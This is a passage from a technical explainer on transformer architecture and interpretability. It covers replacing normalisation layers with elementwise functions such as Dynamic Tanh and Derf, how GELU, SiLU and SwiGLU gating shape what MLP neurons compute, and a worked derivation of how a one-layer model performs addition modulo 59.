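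How far the results extend to current models is also uncertain. The largest model in these studies is GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the RMSNorm models have at most 30 million. Baroni and colleagues adapted their code to Pythia but ran out of time, and their conference slides still list removal beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question. RMSNorm is unlikely to be the obstacle, since GPT-2's mean subtraction can be folded into the weights, leaving the same division that RMSNorm uses. Massive activations may be a more serious obstacle, because Llama and Qwen models have entries in the thousands on their first tokens, and a constant divisor would pass these on at full size. Kanavalau and colleagues note that their experiments didn't test models with outliers on that scale.

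## Training with elementwise functions in place of normalisation

An elementwise function, which applies the same curve to each entry of a vector separately, can cap very large activations, whereas dividing by a constant cannot. Researchers have trained language models of up to 70 billion parameters from scratch with such functions and no normalisation layers. How well this works depends on the amount of data, the optimiser and one sensitive setting.

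### The S-shaped curve

The idea came from plotting what LayerNorm does in three trained transformers, one that classifies images, one that generates them and one for speech. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots each number entering a LayerNorm against the number coming out, before the gain and bias. In early layers the points lay close to a straight line. In most of the deeper layers they formed all or part of an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the ends, like the tanh function.

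This is surprising at first, because LayerNorm divides all of a token's entries by the same number, so the points for any single token lie on a straight line. The S appears because different tokens have lines with different slopes. Take two tokens whose entries already have mean zero:

| Token | Input | Standard deviation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, −1, 1, 3) | 2.24 | (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) |
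| B | (−30, −1, 1, 30) | 21.2 | (−1.41, −0.05, 0.05, 1.41) |

The output rises from −1.34 to 1.34 as the input goes from −3 to 3, but by only another 0.07 as the input goes from 3 to 30. Plotted together, the eight points form a rough S. Only tokens with very large entries have points far from zero, and their lines are shallow because their standard deviations are also large.

About 99% of the points fell in the nearly straight middle part of the curve. The extreme values, beyond ±50 in the image classifier, came from a few coordinates. Zhu and colleagues suggested that normalisation matters mainly because it squashes these values.

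### Dynamic Tanh

Their replacement, Dynamic Tanh (DyT), squashes extreme values without computing any statistics:

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

The gain γ and bias β work as in LayerNorm, and α is a single learned number for the whole layer. With α = 0.5, gain 1 and bias 0, token A becomes (−0.91, −0.46, 0.46, 0.91) and token B becomes (−1.00, −0.46, 0.46, 1.00). DyT caps the 30s much as LayerNorm does, but it gives the 1s the same output in both tokens. LayerNorm makes them almost ten times smaller in token B than in token A.

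Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models on 200 billion tokens, once with RMSNorm and once with DyT:

| Model | Width | Starting α (attention / elsewhere) | Training loss, RMSNorm | Training loss, DyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4,096 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 13B | 5,120 | 0.6 / 0.15 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| 34B | 8,192 | 0.2 / 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 70B | 8,192 | 0.2 / 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Average scores on 15 benchmark tasks were identical to three decimal places at every size. The DyT models also had an extra learned multiplier after the embedding. In image classification, DyT raised the accuracy of the transformer ViT-Base from 82.3% to 82.5% and that of ViT-Large from 83.1% to 83.6%. Results for image generation were mixed, and speech and DNA models performed about the same as with normalisation.

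A starting α of 0.5 worked for almost all the models other than the language models, but Zhu and colleagues searched for good values for each Llama model with training runs of 30 billion tokens. Wider models needed a smaller α, while depth made almost no difference. The layers before attention needed a larger α than the rest.

When tanh was removed from DyT, leaving only multiplication by α, ViT-Base reached 61% accuracy before training diverged. TaperNorm models also end up with purely linear scaling, but they use ordinary normalisation early in training. Removing α instead lowered DyT's accuracy on ViT-Base from 82.5% to 81.1%. During training, α stayed roughly proportional to 1 divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so it scales them much as FakeLN's average divisor does, except that α keeps adjusting during training.

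### Deriving the curve from RMSNorm

Zhu and colleagues chose tanh because it looked right. In *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, Stollenwerk (2025) derives it from RMSNorm. Let y be RMSNorm's output before the gain, for a vector x with d entries. The effect of input entry j on output entry i is

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{y_i y_j}{d}\right)$$

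where δ is 1 if i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Set the effect of each entry on the other entries' outputs to zero.
2. Replace the vector's length ‖x‖ with a constant, 1/α.
3. Solve the equation that remains for each entry, $dy/dx = \alpha\sqrt{d}\,(1 - y^2/d)$, with y = 0 at x = 0.

The solution is $y = \sqrt{d}\,\tanh(\alpha x)$, which is DyT with a factor that the gain can absorb.

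Stollenwerk also gives a more direct route, which starts from the formula used earlier to show the effect of width. With $r_i$ for the length of the vector without entry i, RMSNorm's output is

$$y_i = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^2 + r_i^2}}$$

Replacing $r_i^2$ with a learned constant gives an elementwise function that Stollenwerk calls the Dynamic Inverse Square Root Unit (DyISRU). It describes exactly how RMSNorm transforms one entry when the norm of the other entries stays fixed.

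The DyT and DyISRU curves differ because of step 2, which holds ‖x‖ constant even though it grows with $x_i$. If ‖x‖ is allowed to grow with $x_i$ while $r_i$ stays fixed, the same equation gives DyISRU instead of tanh. Stollenwerk instead identifies step 1 as the approximation that DyT needs and DyISRU avoids, but in DyISRU, too, no entry affects any other entry's output.

Stollenwerk simulated an outlier by drawing 100 random numbers, raising the largest in steps of 5 and applying RMSNorm each time. The best-fitting DyT curve missed the outlier's output, which can be at most 10, by 0.33 on average. DyISRU missed by less than 0.01. The test's design favours DyISRU because the other 99 numbers never change, whereas in a real model they differ from token to token. Stollenwerk trained no models, so the simulation doesn't show which function works better in practice.

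### Searching for a better curve

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, did compare such functions in training, mostly on ViT-Base. They began by altering tanh and similar curves to find out which properties matter:

- **Balance around zero.** Shifting the curve by up to 0.5 sideways made little difference. Shifting it by 2 in any direction made training fail.
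- **Bounded output.** Some curves that grow slowly without limit could be trained, but capping them raised accuracy slightly, typically from 82.2% to 82.4%. Faster-growing curves, including a straight line, failed.
- **Sensitivity near zero.** Flattening tanh between −2 and 2 lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 81.1%, and a flat region from −3 to 3 made training fail.
- **Constant direction.** Curves that rise and then fall, such as a sine wave, reached at most 81.6%. A curve that falls throughout did about as well as one that rises.

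They then compared 16 curves that have all four properties. The best was the error function, erf, a rescaled version of the normal distribution's cumulative probability that levels off faster than tanh. Their layer, called Derf, also has a learned shift s:

$$\text{Derf}(x) = \gamma \odot \text{erf}(\alpha x + s) + \beta$$

The search included DyISRU's curve, which scored 82.3%, compared with 82.6% for tanh and 82.8% for erf. On this evidence, imitating RMSNorm more closely doesn't produce a better replacement.

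| Model | Measure | LayerNorm | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT-Large | Accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| DiT-XL, image generation | FID, lower is better | 19.94 | 20.83 | 18.92 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, speech | Validation loss | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| GPT-2 Small | Validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. Derf performs better than LayerNorm on every model in the comparison except GPT-2, the only language model, where it performs equally well.

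Derf models fit the training images slightly worse than models with normalisation but did better on new images. Chen and colleagues measured each finished model's loss on its own training data, with random augmentation and similar techniques switched off. In all ten models they compared, training loss was lowest with normalisation, higher with Derf and highest with DyT. For ViT-Base, the loss was 0.262 with normalisation, 0.268 with Derf and 0.271 with DyT. Chen and colleagues suggest that models with a fixed curve overfit less because the curve can't adjust to the statistics of each input. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

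### Dependence on data and model size

If elementwise functions work by limiting overfitting, they should help when a model sees the same text many times and hurt when there is plenty of new text. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained GPT-2-style models of five sizes on 1 million to 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with three runs per setting. The table shows the change in validation loss when DyT replaces LayerNorm, so negative numbers favour DyT.

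| Parameters | 1M tokens | 10M tokens | 118M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | −27.3% | +5.9% | +18.8% |
| 124M | −9.6% | −12.3% | +12.8% |
| 354M | +4.3% | −24.1% | +13.4% |
| 1.3B | +2.1% | −1.8% | +10.4% |
| 3.78B | +1.7% | not run | +27.9% |

Training lasted 5,000 steps, in which the smallest model went through the 1-million-token set more than 160 times but the largest set less than one and a half times. On the small set, the LayerNorm model memorised the text, with a training loss of 0.12 and a validation loss of 9.38. DyT limited the memorisation and lowered the validation loss to 6.82, which is still very poor for a language model. On the largest set, DyT raised the loss from 3.63 to 4.31, which nearly doubles the perplexity.

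Verma attributes both effects to saturation, where tanh's inputs are so large that its output barely changes. In the 64-million-parameter model, 49% of DyT's inputs were in this range (|αx| above 2) after training on 1 million tokens, compared with 23% after training on 118 million. But saturation doesn't reliably predict whether DyT helps. In the largest model, saturation reached 80% on 118 million tokens, and DyT had its worst result in the table. A saturation threshold chosen on three of the four smaller model sizes correctly predicted whether DyT would help only half the time on the fourth.

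Three control experiments on the 64-million-parameter model test the explanation more directly:

- **HardTanh.** This function leaves numbers between −1 and 1 alone and clips everything else. It lowered the loss by 33.4% on 1 million tokens and raised it by 25.6% on 118 million. The pattern therefore comes from bounding the values and not from the exact shape of tanh.
- **A different starting α.** On 118 million tokens, the penalty was 42.0% with a starting α of 0.5, 18.8% with the 2.0 used in the main runs, and 15.5% with 3.0. A larger α did better at every step, so the main runs did not use the best setting for this amount of data.
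- **Dropout.** Setting half the entries to zero at random in the LayerNorm model gave a loss of 4.30, almost the same as DyT's 4.31. Verma concludes that DyT acts like strong regularisation. This is weak support, because some dropout rate would match almost any penalty of this size.

DyT does worse than LayerNorm partly because it learns more slowly. On 118 million tokens, the gap between them was 0.68 after 5,000 steps and 0.36 after 10,000.

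Verma trained every model on at most 1.84 tokens per parameter, whereas the compute-optimal ratio is usually estimated at about 20. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, trained Llama-style models at about 20 tokens per parameter. DyT's loss was 3.299 against RMSNorm's 3.216 at 374 million parameters, and 2.894 against 2.877 at 1 billion. These are single runs, and they tuned the settings only on the larger model, which may have put the smaller one at a disadvantage.

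DyT's large losses in Verma's experiments therefore seem to come mostly from short training and an untuned α. The number of tokens per parameter can't be the whole explanation, since Zhu and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model was trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter and still matched RMSNorm. With enough training and careful tuning, DyT seems to raise a language model's loss by a few hundredths at most, and sometimes by no measurable amount. The gains seen with images have not appeared in language models, except when the model has very little training text.

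### Interaction with the MLP's activation function

Verma also trained six small Llama-style models with DyT, and two of them barely improved on their starting loss. To find the cause, Verma replaced one Llama feature at a time and ran each version three times on 118 million tokens. All three runs succeeded when a plain GELU MLP replaced SwiGLU, but two of three failed in each version that kept SwiGLU and changed the position encoding or the form of attention. Every failed run had more than half its DyT inputs in the flat part of tanh, and no successful run did.

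Verma suggests that SwiGLU's multiplication produces larger values, which push the next DyT layer into saturation. However, Zhu and colleagues' Llama models also combined SwiGLU with DyT, and they trained normally with a much smaller starting α.

An earlier result shows a different interaction, in models with no substitute for normalisation at all. Jha and Reagen (2024), in *ReLU's Revival*, trained models of GPT-2 Small's size from scratch on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code, and measured their perplexity on held-out code:

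| | GELU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| With LayerNorm | 2.688 | 2.757 |
| Without LayerNorm | 3.197 | 2.936 |

GELU performs slightly better than ReLU with LayerNorm, but without LayerNorm, ReLU's perplexity is 8.2% lower than GELU's. The same reversal occurred in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. When Jha and Reagen let the model learn the activation function's slope for negative inputs, the slope settled near zero, which makes the function close to ReLU.

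The paper links GELU's poor result to attention. Without LayerNorm, 58% of the attention heads in the GELU model spread their attention very evenly, compared with 23% in the ReLU model. Heads that attend to everything about equally can't pick out relevant tokens. This is a correlation, and it doesn't explain why GELU would make attention more even.

The size of the inputs may be part of the reason, though Jha and Reagen did not test this. Doubling the input to ReLU always doubles its output, but GELU lacks this property. GELU is nearly linear close to zero, giving 0.054 and −0.046 for inputs of 0.1 and −0.1, while for inputs of 3 and −3 it behaves almost exactly like ReLU. Normalisation keeps the inputs in a range where the curve bends. Without it, a GELU layer can drift towards being linear, which can't happen with ReLU.

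*AERO* (2024) later reported the same finding, but it comes from the same group, so it isn't an independent check. Verma's later SwiGLU experiment is related, but it concerns models with DyT. Together, these results suggest that an activation function chosen for models with normalisation may be a poor choice for models without it.

### Gradients in deep networks

*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation for DyT's sensitivity to α. It calculates how much gradients grow as they pass backward through a network with random weights.

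With either kind of layer, each block adds about the same amount to the average squared entry of the residual stream, so after b blocks this average is proportional to b. LayerNorm divides by the square root of that number, which reduces the squared gradient passing through it by a factor proportional to b. Tanh passes gradients only through entries close to zero, where it is steep. The share of such entries falls in proportion to √b, which is slower. Each block therefore multiplies the squared gradient by roughly

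$$1 + \frac{c}{b} \;\text{ with LayerNorm}, \qquad 1 + \frac{c}{\sqrt{b}} \;\text{ with tanh or erf}$$

where c depends on the weights and, for tanh and erf, on α. With c = 0.5 in both cases, 100 blocks multiply the squared gradient by about 11 with LayerNorm and by about 6,200 with tanh. A smaller α slows the growth, but deeper networks need an ever smaller α to keep up with LayerNorm.

The calculation assumes that attention spreads evenly over all tokens. Even so, its predictions were typically within 25% of the measured values in the middle and later layers of a 128-block image transformer. Alekseev then trained image transformers with Derf. Beyond a certain depth they stopped learning, and a smaller starting α raised this limit. An α of 0.1 made training stable but slow. Models with LayerNorm trained about equally fast at every depth. Alekseev ran each setting once, usually for 10 to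 20 passes through the data, so the experiments show where training breaks down but not how well fully trained models would perform.

Zhu and colleagues found that the best α for Llama models hardly changed between 8 and 64 layers, although Alekseev's theory implies that depth should matter. The finding and the theory may be compatible, since the α that gives the lowest loss need not be close to the point where training fails.

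### The missing shared scale

LayerNorm and RMSNorm adapt when activations grow, because the divisor grows with them. An elementwise function has only α, which may adjust too slowly. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026) shows how much this can raise the loss. Abouzeid trained 1-billion-parameter Llama-style models on about 1 billion tokens. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, was either AdamW, the long-standing default, or Muon, a newer alternative. The table shows how much higher the loss was than with RMSNorm and the same optimiser.

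| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| DyT | +0.32 | +0.22 |
| Derf | +0.31 | +0.97 |

With Muon, the weights grew about twice as fast as with AdamW. In the last block, 83% of Derf's outputs ended up within 1% of their limits, compared with 10% under AdamW. Training never crashed, so only the loss showed the problem. DyT avoided it because tanh levels off more slowly than erf and because DyT's α shrank further during training. Starting Derf's α at 0.3 instead of 0.5 removed about 80% of the gap in loss.

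Abouzeid also tried two repairs to separate the effects of saturation and loss of scale. Compressing large values before they reached erf removed the saturation but closed only 49% of the gap. Dividing most of the input by a running estimate of the layer's typical activation size closed 84%. Scale information therefore seems to help beyond preventing saturation, although the compression result comes from a single run. The running estimate is the same for every token, so this experiment doesn't test whether separate estimates for each token are necessary.

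Byun and colleagues' own proposal, Bounded Hyperbolic Tanh (BHyT), comes closer to testing that. It divides by each token's root mean square before applying tanh:

$$\text{BHyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\right)$$

The constants λ and κ keep nearly all entries in the straight part of the tanh curve. With λ = 1 and κ = 10, an entry equal to the root mean square becomes tanh(0.1), or about 0.1, while one 30 times larger becomes tanh(3), which is almost 1. BHyT is in effect RMSNorm with a soft cap on outliers. It saves some time by computing the exact scale only once per block, before attention, and using that value and the attention weights to estimate the scale needed before the MLP. A BHyT model isn't norm-free, because it still computes a statistic for every token.

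In the experiments where DyT trailed RMSNorm, BHyT beat both. Its loss was 3.207 at 374 million parameters and 2.802 at 1 billion, 0.092 below DyT at both sizes. DyT and BHyT both cap extreme values with tanh, so BHyT's advantage most likely comes from giving each token its own scale. But Byun and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each method and ran each only once.

Like LayerNorm, DyT and Derf stop extreme values from reaching the next layer at full size. With a well-chosen α, they also bring a layer's typical inputs into a suitable range. However, they don't divide all of a token's entries by the same number, as LayerNorm does. DyT also distorts the proportions between a token's entries, turning token B's 30:1 ratio into about 2:1, whereas RMSNorm preserves them exactly before the gain.

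Mechanisms that rely on the shared divisor can't work the same way in these models. In the earlier four-entry example, an entropy neuron halved three logits by writing a large number into the fourth entry. With DyT as the final layer, the same number would leave the other three entries unchanged, so the model would need another way to lower its confidence. The Llama results suggest that models can learn adequate alternatives. A DyT model may therefore compute its predictions differently from an RMSNorm model, even one with the same loss, so explanations of its internals won't necessarily apply to the RMSNorm model.

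## What activation functions and gates compute inside MLP neurons

Each neuron makes its own separate contribution to an MLP's output. For a plain MLP, leaving out the biases,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(r_i\cdot x)\,w_i$$

where $x$ is the normalised vector that the MLP receives, $r_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, and $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. Neuron $i$ takes the dot product of $x$ with $r_i$, its reading direction. The result, called the pre-activation, is large when $x$ points the same way as $r_i$ and negative when it points the opposite way. The activation function $f$ turns this number into the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds that multiple of $w_i$, its writing direction, to the residual stream.

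*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a neuron in a transformer with GELU MLPs, neuron 2002 in layer 10, whose writing direction favours the word "around". Adding the neuron's reading direction to the residual stream at layer 8 raised its activation by 24.1 standard deviations, and "around" rose from 1,116th to 32nd among the predicted tokens. With the neuron ablated, the same addition moved the word only from 981st to 869th, so about 90% of the effect passed through this neuron. The average for twelve neurons was 86%. Because the activation was so extreme, the experiment does not show what the neuron does on ordinary text. Most neurons are also harder to describe than this one. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on the context.

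The same structure can store facts. The reading directions pick out a subject, such as France, and the writing directions supply the answer, such as Paris. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP of a one-layer transformer with another that stored different facts. The transformer gave the new answers without further training, and its loss on unrelated tokens rose by only about 3%.

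### How the three functions treat negative inputs

The choice of activation function determines what a neuron writes when its input is negative.

| Function | $z=-4$ | $z=-2$ | $z=-0.5$ | $z=0.5$ | $z=2$ | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| GELU | −0.0001 | −0.046 | −0.154 | 0.346 | 1.954 | −0.170, at $z=-0.75$ |
| SiLU | −0.072 | −0.238 | −0.189 | 0.311 | 1.762 | −0.278, at $z=-1.28$ |

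A ReLU neuron writes nothing for any negative input. GELU and SiLU dip below zero and then return towards it, so a neuron with a slightly negative input writes a small amount in the reverse direction. This output carries some information about how negative the input was, but the input cannot always be recovered from it. For example, SiLU gives about −0.19 for both −0.5 and −2.5.

Negative inputs to activation functions are very common. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, trained image networks and a small GPT with six activation functions, and typically 60% to 80% of the pre-activations were negative. They trace this to the first steps of training, when the mostly positive outputs of such activation functions cause gradient descent to lower the weights in later layers on average.

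ReLU, GELU and SiLU all satisfy $f(z) - f(-z) = z$, so $f(z)$ equals $z/2$ plus a symmetrical part that is the same for $z$ and $-z$. For ReLU the symmetrical part is $|z|/2$. For GELU and SiLU it is a rounded version of $|z|/2$ that looks like a parabola near zero. Together, the $z/2$ terms of all the neurons multiply $x$ by the fixed matrix $\tfrac12 W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, so all of a plain MLP's nonlinearity comes from the symmetrical parts.

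### Gating as multiplication

A SwiGLU neuron has two reading directions, the gate vector $g$ and the up vector $u$, which are rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. It adds

$$\text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\,w$$

to the residual stream. The table gives the activation, the number that multiplies $w$, for several pairs of readings.

| Gate reading $g\cdot x$ | Up reading $u\cdot x$ | Activation |
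|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |
| −6 | 2 | −0.03 |

A SwiGLU neuron can respond to a conjunction because its activation is large only when both of its readings are large. A plain neuron adds its readings before applying the activation function, so readings of 6 and 0 have the same effect as readings of 3 and 3. In a SwiGLU neuron, the first pair gives an activation of 0 and the second gives 8.57. A negative bias lets a plain neuron ignore weak evidence, but enough evidence of one kind will still make up for a lack of the other.

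When the gate reading is strongly positive, the sign of the up reading determines whether the neuron adds $w$ or subtracts it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a neuron in OLMo 7B, an open SwiGLU model. Its gate reading is positive when the residual stream does not already favour the word "when". The neuron then promotes "when" if the stream favours other time-related words, and suppresses it further if not.

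SiLU is the sum of a linear part, $z/2$, and a part that is symmetrical about zero. The linear part contributes half the product of the two readings, the same product that a bilinear MLP computes. The symmetrical part adds to this contribution when the gate reading is positive and nearly cancels it when the gate reading is strongly negative.

### Classes of gated neurons

Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by the cosine similarity between the output vector $w$ and each of the two reading directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They treat two vectors as aligned if their cosine is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Reversing both $u$ and $w$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged but flips the sign of the cosine between $w$ and the gate vector, so only the size of that cosine matters.

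| | Gate vector aligned with output | Gate vector not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Up vector points the same way as output** | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| **Up vector points the opposite way** | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| **Up vector not aligned** | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

If a neuron's up and output vectors both represent the word "review" and its gate vector represents the expectation of a verb, it is a conditional enrichment neuron. When a verb is likely, it strengthens any evidence for or against "review" already in the residual stream. A conditional depletion neuron would weaken that evidence. The neuron for "when" is a proportional change neuron, because its gate and output vectors are aligned and the up reading sets the sign and size of what it writes.

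The classification needs only the weights, so Gerstner and Schütze could apply it to every MLP neuron in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama 3.2 3B, about 75% of neurons had an output unrelated to either reading direction. More than four in five of the rest were conditional enrichment neurons. These were concentrated in layers 7 to 11, where half of all neurons wrote along a direction that they also read. Neurons that wrote along a direction they read were rarer in the last few layers, and many of them there were depletion or proportional change neurons. All 12 models broadly followed the same pattern, with a median cosine between the up and output vectors that was positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end.

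Chance can't explain these alignments, because random vectors of Llama 3.2 3B's width (3,072) rarely have a cosine beyond 0.06. However, even the enrichment neurons seldom have a cosine close to 1, so they do more than amplify what is already in the stream. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons add related information, such as something about Dublin when the stream represents Ireland, and that depletion neurons later remove information the final prediction doesn't need. They didn't test either idea with ablations.

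The results also differ from those for GPT-2, where Gurnee and colleagues found depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers. This may be because GPT-2 lacks gating, but the models differ in other ways too.

In most gated neurons, the gate and up vectors are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors would be, but the two readings can still be about the same concept. For example, if a model represents a concept as the direction (1, 1), the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with it. A neuron that uses (1, 0) for both readings has a positive activation whenever the first coordinate is positive, which is half the plane. A neuron that uses one vector for each reading has a large positive activation only where both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In one OLMo neuron, both readings indicate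 that "well" is a likely next word, and the strongest activation came after "Oh". Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples from the last layers and looked for neurons that were easy to interpret, so double checking may be less common elsewhere.

One of their examples depends on SiLU's dip below zero. A depletion neuron in OLMo's last layer has an output vector that points away from "again", so a positive activation suppresses the word. After the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate reading is slightly negative and the up reading is positive. The activation is therefore slightly negative and the neuron promotes "again" a little, whereas with ReLU in the gate the activation would be zero and the neuron would have no effect.

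### Whether models use slightly negative inputs

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether this matters for a model's performance. They looked for neurons whose pre-activations, collected over many tokens, are furthest from a bell-shaped distribution, and called them Wasserstein neurons after the distance measure they used. These neurons often have very different pre-activations for similar inputs.

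In three SwiGLU models with about 8 billion parameters, they took the top 1% of these neurons in each layer and replaced every negative gate reading with zero, so the neurons wrote nothing in those cases. They did not change the weights or the positive gate readings. As a first control, they made the same change to a random 1% of neurons. As a second, they made it to the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, using enough of them to raise perplexity by the same amount as the original change. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

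The table shows accuracy on BLiMP and TSE, two tests of grammar. Each item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Test | Original | Wasserstein neurons (1%) | Equal perplexity control | Random neurons (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
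| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

In Llama and Mistral, the change brought TSE scores close to chance, while neither control lowered them by more than 0.3 points. On eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and reading, Llama's scores fell by an average of 4 points when the Wasserstein neurons were changed, but by 11 points in the equal perplexity control. The contrast was weaker in Qwen. Its grammar scores fell much less, and changing the Wasserstein neurons did more harm than the control on four of the eight other tests. The evidence that these models use negative inputs is therefore strong, but the link to grammar is less general.

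A neuron in Pythia 1.4B, which has plain GELU MLPs, shows how negative inputs could carry grammatical information. Kong and colleagues took 1,000 random pairs of tokens and selected the ten that the neuron separates most, relative to how similar the inputs are. Most involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative but by different amounts. GELU preserves some of that difference. For example, it turns −0.5 and −3 into −0.154 and −0.004, whereas ReLU would turn both into 0. In Llama, the most separated pairs more often had one positive and one negative pre-activation.

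Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of SiLU's negative outputs in Llama. Doing this to 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, while setting the same neurons' negative gate values to zero only about doubled it. They conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. But reversing a number's sign changes it twice as much as setting it to zero, so some of the extra damage may come from the larger change.

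These experiments involved no retraining, so they show only that the later layers depend on the small negative outputs, not that a model needs such outputs to learn grammar. OPT, a family of language models from Meta, uses ReLU, which has no negative outputs, so it must handle grammar some other way.

### A worked example: addition modulo 59

Researchers can explain what all the neurons in a very small model compute together. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that adds two whole numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The model has 512 ReLU neurons and no normalisation layers. Its attention is fixed and gives both numbers equal weight, so ReLU is the only nonlinear function before the softmax.

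Earlier work showed that models like this one represent numbers as points on circles. Let $k = 2\pi n/59$ for some whole number $n$. The embedding represents the number $a$ by the pair $(\cos ka, \sin ka)$, so adding 59 to $a$ gives the same point. The main model in the study uses four circles, with $n$ equal to 12, 18, 21 and 22. For each circle, the computation has three steps.

1. Attention averages the points for the two inputs, $a$ and $b$. With $\theta = k(a+b)/2$, the average is $\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\big)\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$.
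2. Each neuron has its own reading direction on the circle, which an angle $\varphi$ describes. Its pre-activation is proportional to $\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos(\theta+\varphi)$.
3. The neuron applies ReLU and adds the result to the logit of every possible answer $c$, multiplied by $\cos(kc+2\varphi)$.

Nobody had explained how step 3 leads to the right answer. Yip and colleagues noticed that the angle in the output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in the input weights, and that the neurons' angles cover the circle roughly evenly. The sum over neurons is then an approximation to an integral over $\varphi$. The factor $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$ is the same for every neuron, so its absolute value comes out in front. If the factor is negative, the effect is the same as turning every $\varphi$ by half a circle, which turns $2\varphi$ by a full circle and changes nothing. This leaves

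$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}(\cos(\theta+\varphi))\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi$$

Yip and colleagues calculate this integral directly. Writing ReLU's output as a sum of waves gives the same answer and also shows which part of ReLU does the work:

$$\text{ReLU}(\cos t) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\cos t + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2t - \frac{2}{15\pi}\cos 4t + \dots$$

Set $t = \theta+\varphi$, multiply each term by $\cos(kc+2\varphi)$ and integrate over the full circle. The product of two waves with different frequencies integrates to zero, so the only term that survives is the second harmonic, $\cos 2t$. The rule $\cos A\cos B = \tfrac12[\cos(A-B)+\cos(A+B)]$ then gives

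$$\frac{2}{3\pi}\cdot\frac12\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\big[\cos(2\theta-kc)+\cos(2\theta+kc+4\varphi)\big]d\varphi = \frac23\cos(2\theta-kc) = \frac23\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

because the second cosine in the bracket also integrates to zero. The result is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 59. A wrong answer can come close on one circle, but it is unlikely to do so on all four.

ReLU's second harmonic comes entirely from its symmetrical part, $|z|/2$. The linear part, $z/2$, produces only the $\cos t$ term, which integrates to zero. Any function that produces a second harmonic could therefore replace ReLU, and squaring is the simplest. Since $\cos^2 t = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos 2t$, the integral becomes $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\cos(k(a+b-c))$. With ReLU, the higher harmonics leave a small error for any finite number of neurons. Squaring produces no higher harmonics, so three neurons with evenly spaced angles would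 give the exact result for each circle. But it also squares the factor $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$, which weakens the signal when that factor is small.

### How accurate the explanation is

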